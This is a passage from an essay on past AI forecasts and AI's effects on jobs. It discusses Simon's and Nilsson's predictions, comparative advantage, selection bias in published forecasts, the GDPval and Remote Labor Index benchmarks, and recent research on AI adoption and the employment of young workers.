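The article explains part of the difficulty. In one example, a car runs over a toy in a driveway, and the word "it" refers to the accident, the toy and the driveway in turn. As with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, a listener needs knowledge that the words don't supply. But programs that drew conclusions from stored facts got slower as they stored more, so a machine with enough facts to follow the conversation might be too slow to do so. Firschein and his colleagues knew that people tend to overestimate the near future and underestimate the distant one, yet the prototype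 dates for speech were still decades too early.

AI researchers in the early 1970s were mostly cautious about human-level intelligence, as Michie's poll showed, but the experts in this study were as overconfident about conversation and teaching as the famous optimists had been about chess. Someone planning a business would have relied on the predicted dates for products.

The organisers acknowledged weaknesses in their study. The three rounds together took each expert about five hours, and some who disliked the method answered half-heartedly. The experts also rated their own expertise, and most called themselves moderately expert. The organisers therefore suspected that real experts had underrated themselves and novices had overrated themselves, which made it hard to give the best-informed answers more weight.

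The study also covered whether the products and their effects were desirable, and several of the published comments express unease. The identification system might help governments monitor people. Factory robots might put production workers out of work, which the article called a potentially serious economic and social problem. According to the article, the talking typewriter might well displace secretaries or change their work.

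The forecast was roughly right about typists, who did lose their jobs in large numbers, but it was wrong about which machine would replace them. Most of the jobs disappeared before computers could take dictation accurately, because word processors made corrections easy and managers began to type their own letters.

### Why published forecasts lean towards early dates

Historians who want to know what early researchers expected usually start with what those researchers published. This risks selection bias, a systematic difference between the cases collected and the ones left out.

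Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and 20 of them expect human-level machines within twenty years. Exciting forecasts are more fun to write and easier to publish, so one in four of these optimists publishes a date, compared with one in forty of the other 80. A historian will find five early dates and two late ones, and conclude that 71 per cent of the field was optimistic when the true figure was 20 per cent.

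The best-known collection has this problem and others. Contractors assembled it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in California concerned about the dangers of AI. Muehlhauser sorted its 65 individual forecasts by where they came from:

- 5 from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971
- 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s
- 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012
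- 29 from everyone else

These add up to 75, so at least one number is wrong. Muehlhauser also writes that the three named groups account for about 70 per cent of the forecasts. Together they have 46, which is 71 per cent of 65 but only 61 per cent of 75, so the last number should probably be 19.

After the correction, only five of the 65 forecasts come from the founders of the field before 1971, far too few to show what their colleagues thought. The institute had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists had helped found the institute. The contractors may have collected so many forecasts from these two groups because they already knew where to find them.

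Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the collection in 2012 and found that more than a third of the forecasters expected AI in roughly 15 to 25 years. They also found little difference between experts and non-experts. In a follow-up, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Sotala assigned each published forecast to the nearest option in Michie's questionnaire. Michie's respondents were clearly more pessimistic than people who had chosen to publish.

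Sotala treated this as a single piece of evidence, which is about right. The published forecasts came from many decades and Michie's all came from one year, so some of the gap may reflect when the forecasts were made rather than who chose to make them. But there are so few early forecasts that the poll is still important evidence. Grace found only 11 other forecasts from before 1980 in the collection, compared with Michie's 63.

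Surveys can suffer from selection bias too. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Those at the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general ones. This is unsurprising, since people who think a goal is close are more likely to attend a meeting about it.

### How wording changes the date

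Experts were more cautious in 1972 than half a century later, and they have not always said twenty years. Michie's respondents in 1972 gave a median of fifty years. Grace found in 2015 that most surveys since then had given thirty to forty. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 24 years, by 2047.

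However, the answers depend heavily on the question. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the date for that was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. Perhaps people think of things like writing a report when asked about tasks, and of nurses and judges when asked about occupations. The same researchers can look optimistic or sceptical if only one of the dates is quoted.

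In the 2018 conference survey, a small change in the standard made a large difference to the forecasts. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5 per cent of the tasks people are paid to do, and gave an even chance that they could do 90 per cent in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50. The last nine percentage points were expected to take as long as the rise from 21.5 to 90 per cent. Bar-Hillel had made much the same point about translation in 1960.

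Researchers also change their minds, though it is hard to measure by how much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when people who had answered one survey answered a later one, their combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small, and the change was not statistically significant.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, their median forecast for the date was 2050.

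The 2050 date applies only if such a system is ever built, so an expert who held both median views would give a 40 per cent chance, half of the 80 per cent, of having one by then. An even chance would come some years later. Michie avoided this complication by including "more than 50 years" among his options, which gave people who thought it would never happen an answer to choose.

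## Which jobs machines would take: Simon in 1960 and Nilsson in 1984

Herbert Simon in 1960 and Nils Nilsson in 1984 made forecasts about paid work, while most early forecasters only named abilities that machines would gain. Simon expected machines to become able to do every job, but he also expected people to stay employed. Nilsson, who had helped to build the robot Shakey, expected AI to remove most of the need for human labour. He thought people should welcome this, as long as they could get an income some other way.

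### Simon's sentence and its date

Simon said that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *This week in The History of AI* traces the sentence to his book *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), and Muehlhauser also dates it 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980. AGIRecord, a website that scores forecasts about AI, dates the sentence 1965 and counts it as wrong by 1985. It cites *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), a book in which Simon reprinted earlier work. The later date may come from confusion between the two books, which a reading list, *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, treats as one book with two titles.

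In the full passage, Simon begins this sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically". The first is about what machines would be able to do, and the second is about what employers would still pay people to do. He expected people to keep:

- work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, including some manual work and operating machines such as earth-movers
- some kinds of problem solving that follow no set procedure
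- some services in which dealing with people face to face is essential

He also expected people to spend somewhat less time on an organisation's daily work and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did it.

Simon gave his reasons in an essay of the same year, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which looked ahead to 1985. There he made an even bolder prediction about technology, that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation, but he added that this "says nothing of how we shall use them". The economist Richard Langlois quotes the essay at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002).

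Simon and Newell had already made this distinction in a 1959 RAND paper, *What have computers to do with management?* They expected that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences.

### Comparative advantage with two tasks

Simon's argument depends on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. Suppose a firm has one computer and one clerk, and each works eight hours a day. In an hour the computer can check 100 invoices or settle 20 complaints, while the clerk can check 5 invoices or settle 10 complaints. The computer is faster at both tasks, but 20 times as fast at invoices and only twice as fast at complaints. The firm has 80 complaints a day to settle and wants to check as many invoices as it can.

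| Who settles the 80 complaints | Computer's day | Clerk's day | Invoices checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4 hours on complaints, 4 on invoices | 8 hours on invoices | 400 + 40 = 440 |
| Clerk | 8 hours on invoices | 8 hours on complaints | 800 |

The firm checks 360 more invoices by giving the complaints to the clerk, even though the computer settles them faster.

Simon used the same reasoning about offices. If computers were a thousand times as fast as bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times as fast as stenographers at dictation, he expected employers to have relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. If computers were a hundred times as fast as executives at making investment decisions but only ten times as fast at handling employee grievances, he expected executives to handle the grievances.

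The principle does not guarantee good wages. In the example, the clerk's help is valuable because the firm has only one computer. Suppose the firm can rent as many more as it likes for $40 an hour each. A computer then settles a complaint for $2, so a clerk who settles ten an hour is worth up to $20 an hour. If the rent falls to $4, the clerk is worth up to $2 an hour. The firm would still hire the clerk at a low enough wage, but nobody could live on it. Simon's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that people will have useful work, but a weaker reason to expect that it will pay well.

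Simon used bookkeepers and stenographers only as an illustration, but their numbers in the United States moved the opposite way from his example. By 1980 there were more bookkeepers than in 1960 and far fewer stenographers. Offices had bought dictation machines, which recorded a letter for any typist to type up later. Simon's comparison of computers with stenographers left out these machines, which reduced the need for stenographers even though they couldn't understand speech.

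### Both halves of the forecast in 1980

The half of Simon's prediction about technology failed completely. In 1980 machines could not hold an ordinary conversation, translate reliably or recognise everyday objects, and a robot needed hours to cross a room. Langlois cites a 1994 interview in which Simon said that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess. That claim is hard to reconcile with the failure of this prediction.

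The half about jobs did much better.

| Work Simon expected people to keep | Who did it in 1980 | Where machines stood by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling rough surroundings | People | People still do most of it, though some mines use driverless trucks |
| Some problem solving without a set procedure | People, with a few programs giving advice | Language models do parts of it |
| Face-to-face service | People | People, except where customers accept a screen instead |
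| Maintaining the system | People | People, though AI writes a good deal of the software |

Langlois thinks the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well". That is a fair judgment of Simon's list of jobs, but his explanation had not been tested by 1980. He expected people to keep this work because machines would be relatively better at other things. Machines couldn't do most of it at all, so employers couldn't choose between machines and people.

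Simon also judged correctly which abilities would be hardest for machines. He wrote in the essay that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from replacing the brain's ability to solve problems. Moravec published the observation now known as Moravec's paradox 28 years later. But Simon badly underestimated how long it would take to duplicate the brain's problem solving, saying it would be surprising if nobody had done it within a decade.

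### Routine and non-routine work

Simon pointed out that engineers can make a machine cope with varied surroundings either by making the machine more flexible or by making the surroundings simpler. Langlois's example is crossing the American continent. The first western explorers walked and climbed, using the flexibility of the human body. A steam locomotive can't climb over rocks, so the railway companies levelled the ground and laid track.

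Simplifying the surroundings is usually cheaper when there is a lot of identical work, and it changes which jobs are left. A production line works quickly as long as it receives the parts it was designed for, but people still have to handle parts that don't fit and anything else nobody planned for. Langlois calls these workers buffers because they stand between a fast, rigid system and an unpredictable world. A professor acts as a buffer when she turns an essay into a letter grade that the registrar's office can process.

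Machines can also handle variety if all the possibilities are known in advance. A computer maker can let customers choose from a menu of processors and memory, and an automated system can assemble what they order. A person has to handle requests for anything that isn't on the menu.

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tested a similar idea in 2003. They called a task routine if it follows rules that a programmer can write out, and combined the US Department of Labor's ratings of what each occupation involves with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They found that from the 1970s Americans did less and less routine work, both in offices and with their hands, and more work analysing problems or dealing with people. The shift was larger in industries that computerised faster. This is what one would expect if computers took over routine tasks, though it doesn't prove that they caused the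 whole shift.

Autor and David Dorn later found that another kind of work on Simon's list had grown. Service occupations such as caring, cleaning and serving food rose from about 10 per cent of the hours Americans worked in 1980 to about 13 per cent in 2005. Their share had not grown in the decades before 1980, so Simon's forecast fits the 25 years after his deadline better than the 20 years before it. Many of these jobs pay poorly, so comparative advantage can leave people with work but not good wages.

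Langlois expected all this to continue, arguing that it would keep making economic sense to build machines that do one narrow thing well and leave the varied work to people. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2002, but language models count against it. A company can train one model at enormous cost and spread that cost over thousands of uses, from drafting contracts to writing software. Nobody has to write out rules for each use, so the line that Autor and his colleagues drew no longer marks what computers can do in an office, though it still works fairly well for physical jobs.

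### Nilsson's argument of 1984

By the early 1980s, companies were paying for expert systems, AI programs that offer a specialist's knowledge to people who lack it. Nilsson published "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income" in AI Magazine in summer 1984, and the essay also appeared in a book from an Austrian project on the effects of AI. Trappl (1986), in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that developers had probably built more than 1,000 expert systems. But he described speech understanding as still in its infancy, and wrote that industrial robots could not sense, reason or plan. Nilsson was therefore extrapolating a long way from what machines could do.

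Nilsson argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. Economists usually answer such claims by pointing out that earlier machines created jobs as well as destroying them, but Nilsson thought AI could do many of the new jobs too. For example, a weaver replaced by a power loom can work minding the loom only if no machine can do that more cheaply.

Nilsson wrote in 1984 that many AI scientists expected machines to equal and surpass human mental abilities "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty", which would be 2004 and 2034.

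Nilsson didn't consider unemployment a problem in itself. He thought most people would rather do something other than their present jobs but fear losing them because jobs provide income and, for many, a sense of purpose. He wanted society to separate income from work. One way was to give people part ownership of automated industry. The engineer James Albus, whose work Nilsson drew on, had proposed a national fund that would invest in industry and pay every citizen a dividend.

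### The replies in AI Magazine

The magazine printed five letters about the essay, with a response from Nilsson, in *Letters to the Editor* (1985). Robert Park of Ohio attacked the premise, doubting that a machine would ever master a language just by listening and watching, as every child has done by the age of five. Nilsson answered that he wouldn't want to bet on such barriers holding. Language models have since mastered language, though not in the way a child does.

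Nilsson had suggested that there might be little reason to work after another fifty years of automation. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania made the best historical argument against this. He replied that automation had already progressed greatly in the fifty years since the average working week was last reduced, yet many more people had jobs than in the 1930s. He added that automation had brought one personal tragedy after another to the workers it displaced. He expected both employment and unemployment to continue, and he asked how many factories had ever held a vote on whether to automate.

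Nilsson replied that workers would vote differently if they had a third choice. The first two were to automate and lose a dull job along with its income, or to refuse and keep both. The third was to automate, use the higher output to pay themselves an income, and have more free time. He admitted that technologists could supply only half of this third option and that society would have to provide the rest.

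This is a good answer about what workers would want, but it doesn't answer Drager's question of who would let them vote. Joop Schopman of the University of Utrecht made a related objection. He agreed that AI and other new technology would cause enormous unemployment, but he thought the owners of fully automated factories would move to tax havens rather than support everybody else. Such moves would reduce the income of a fund like the one Albus proposed less than they would reduce tax revenue, because shareholders still receive dividends when a company moves, but somebody would first have to pay for the shares.

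Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida worried that the people who would still have to work might resent everyone else's leisure and become as dissatisfied as the unemployed of his own day.

Drager has been right so far. About 105 million Americans had jobs in 1984 and more than 160 million did in 2025, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs rose slightly. But this is weaker evidence against Nilsson than it looks, because he expected work to disappear when machines would be able to do nearly all of it, and for most of those forty years they could do very little of it.

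### The employment test

In another AI Magazine article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005), Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. It would measure machines' progress by the share of paid human jobs they can do acceptably.

To apply the test, researchers sample jobs from a broad list of paid work. Nilsson used America's Job Bank, an online register of vacancies, which included jobs as different as planning conferences and cleaning hotel rooms. The researchers then check whether a machine can do each job to the standard an employer would expect of a person. The machine passes if it has the ability, and the test deliberately ignores whether anyone hires it.

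Nilsson preferred testing machines on jobs to testing them in conversation, partly because a program's score can rise one job at a time, while the Turing test is pass or fail. Jobs are also harder to fake, since a program that plans conferences has to book the right hotel, whereas a chatbot can pass the Turing test by pretending to be a teenager who doesn't know much.

He wanted a general system that could learn and that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, an idea close to the child machine Turing described in 1950. He didn't want researchers to raise the score by writing a separate program for each job.

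A machine's score depends on how researchers sample jobs. If they draw job titles at random, bookbinders count as much as nurses. If they weight each title by the number of people who hold it, a machine that could only drive lorries would score much higher than one that could only bind books. Weighting is more useful for estimating how much work machines could take over.

Nobody has carried out the employment test as Nilsson described it. The closest attempts cover only work that people do on computers.

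### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI published GDPval, a test of work tasks, in September 2025. Its researchers chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American output, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a care plan. A typical task took a person about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which.

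At its launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These numbers are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The models received clear instructions and the files they needed, and they made one attempt with no client to consult. In most real jobs, finding out what the client wants is part of the work. The judges agreed with each other only about 71 per cent of the time. OpenAI was reporting the scores of its own models, though it published 220 of the tasks so that others could check.

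The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, worth about $140,000 in total. The projects included product animations, architectural plans and small video games, and took a person 29 hours on average. Each AI system received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

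The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75 per cent. Many failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open, videos that were much too short and drawings in which a house changed from one view to the next. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so the figure is probably higher now.

Both tests compared models with professionals in the autumn of 2025, but the best score was 47.6 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the freelance projects. This is partly because the freelance projects involved a lot of video, sound and three-dimensional design, which language models handled badly, while GDPval involved many documents and spreadsheets. The freelance projects were also about four times as long. A client can't use a one-minute animation that is broken for ten seconds, but a judge comparing two reports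 may prefer the one with a small mistake.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to what Nilsson had in mind, because the machine has to deliver complete, acceptable work. But it excludes projects that need teamwork or discussion with the client, and a project is much smaller than a job. A freelancer also has to find customers, agree on a price and fix whatever the customers don't like.

One can make a very rough estimate of the score on the employment test. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman calculated in 2020 that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home. Suppose machines can do none of the other jobs. The score would be about 1.4 per cent if machines could do 3.75 per cent of the home-based jobs, and about 31 per cent if they could do 83 per cent of them. Neither figure is a proper measurement, because both count tasks or projects as whole jobs. The range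 is so wide that a headline score is a poor guide to how many jobs machines can do.

### How many American firms use AI

A machine that passes the employment test changes employment only if employers adopt it. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a very large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share answering yes had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. About 10 per cent said yes in the autumn of 2025 to an earlier version of the question, but those answers shouldn't be treated as part of the same trend because that version asked only about using AI to produce goods or services.

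The survey has other limits. It counts a bakery and a bank as one firm each, so small firms dominate the result. A business can answer yes whether it has changed its whole way of working or its owner has only used a chatbot to write an advertisement. Some employees also use AI without telling their managers.

Even so, the figure helps explain why high test scores have had little effect on total employment. If 22 per cent of workers are in firms that use AI, and it saves them a fifth of the time on a quarter of their work, the saving is 0.22 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 1.1 per cent of all working hours. The economy can easily absorb that by producing slightly more.

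Checking reduces the saving further. On GDPval, models worked roughly a hundred times as fast as the experts. When OpenAI's researchers included the time for an expert to review GPT-5's work and redo the bad results, the gain in speed fell to well under twofold. And even if a model can do 83 per cent of an accountant's tasks, a firm has to reorganise the work so that fewer accountants do the rest, which takes time.

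As with translation, customers may also order more once the work gets cheaper, so a firm that works faster may still need all its staff.

### The employment of young workers

Total employment can hide changes for particular groups. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford looked for such changes in the payroll records of ADP, which cover millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and followed employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. In August 2025 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in a similar way.

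The Stanford group compared workers within the same firm, so a firm shrinking for other reasons would not by itself produce the result. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them learn or improve their work. In an August 2026 update, the three researchers put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers, but reported no widespread displacement of workers.

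Other factors could explain the timing. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. That would have hurt beginners in software anyway. The Stanford researchers still found a gap when they left out technology firms, so the cutbacks are less likely to explain the whole gap. ADP's customers also aren't a random sample of employers.

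Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found a similar pattern in 2025 using job histories and advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. Junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. The adopters mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they had. As with Amazon's hiring plans, this kind of replacement is easy to miss because the people who would have been hired work somewhere else or are still looking for a job.

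In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. In 2025 they reported that using chatbots had made practically no difference to pay or hours. Users said they saved only about 3 per cent of their time. The study mostly covers 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker, and an average over all workers could hide a fall in pay or hours among beginners.

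If the American results are right, comparative advantage now differs between age groups as well as between people and machines. A language model can supply the textbook knowledge a beginner has, but not an experienced worker's knowledge of which customer will complain and which rule nobody follows. Firms that stop hiring beginners save money at first, but they will later have to find experienced workers who learned the job somewhere else.
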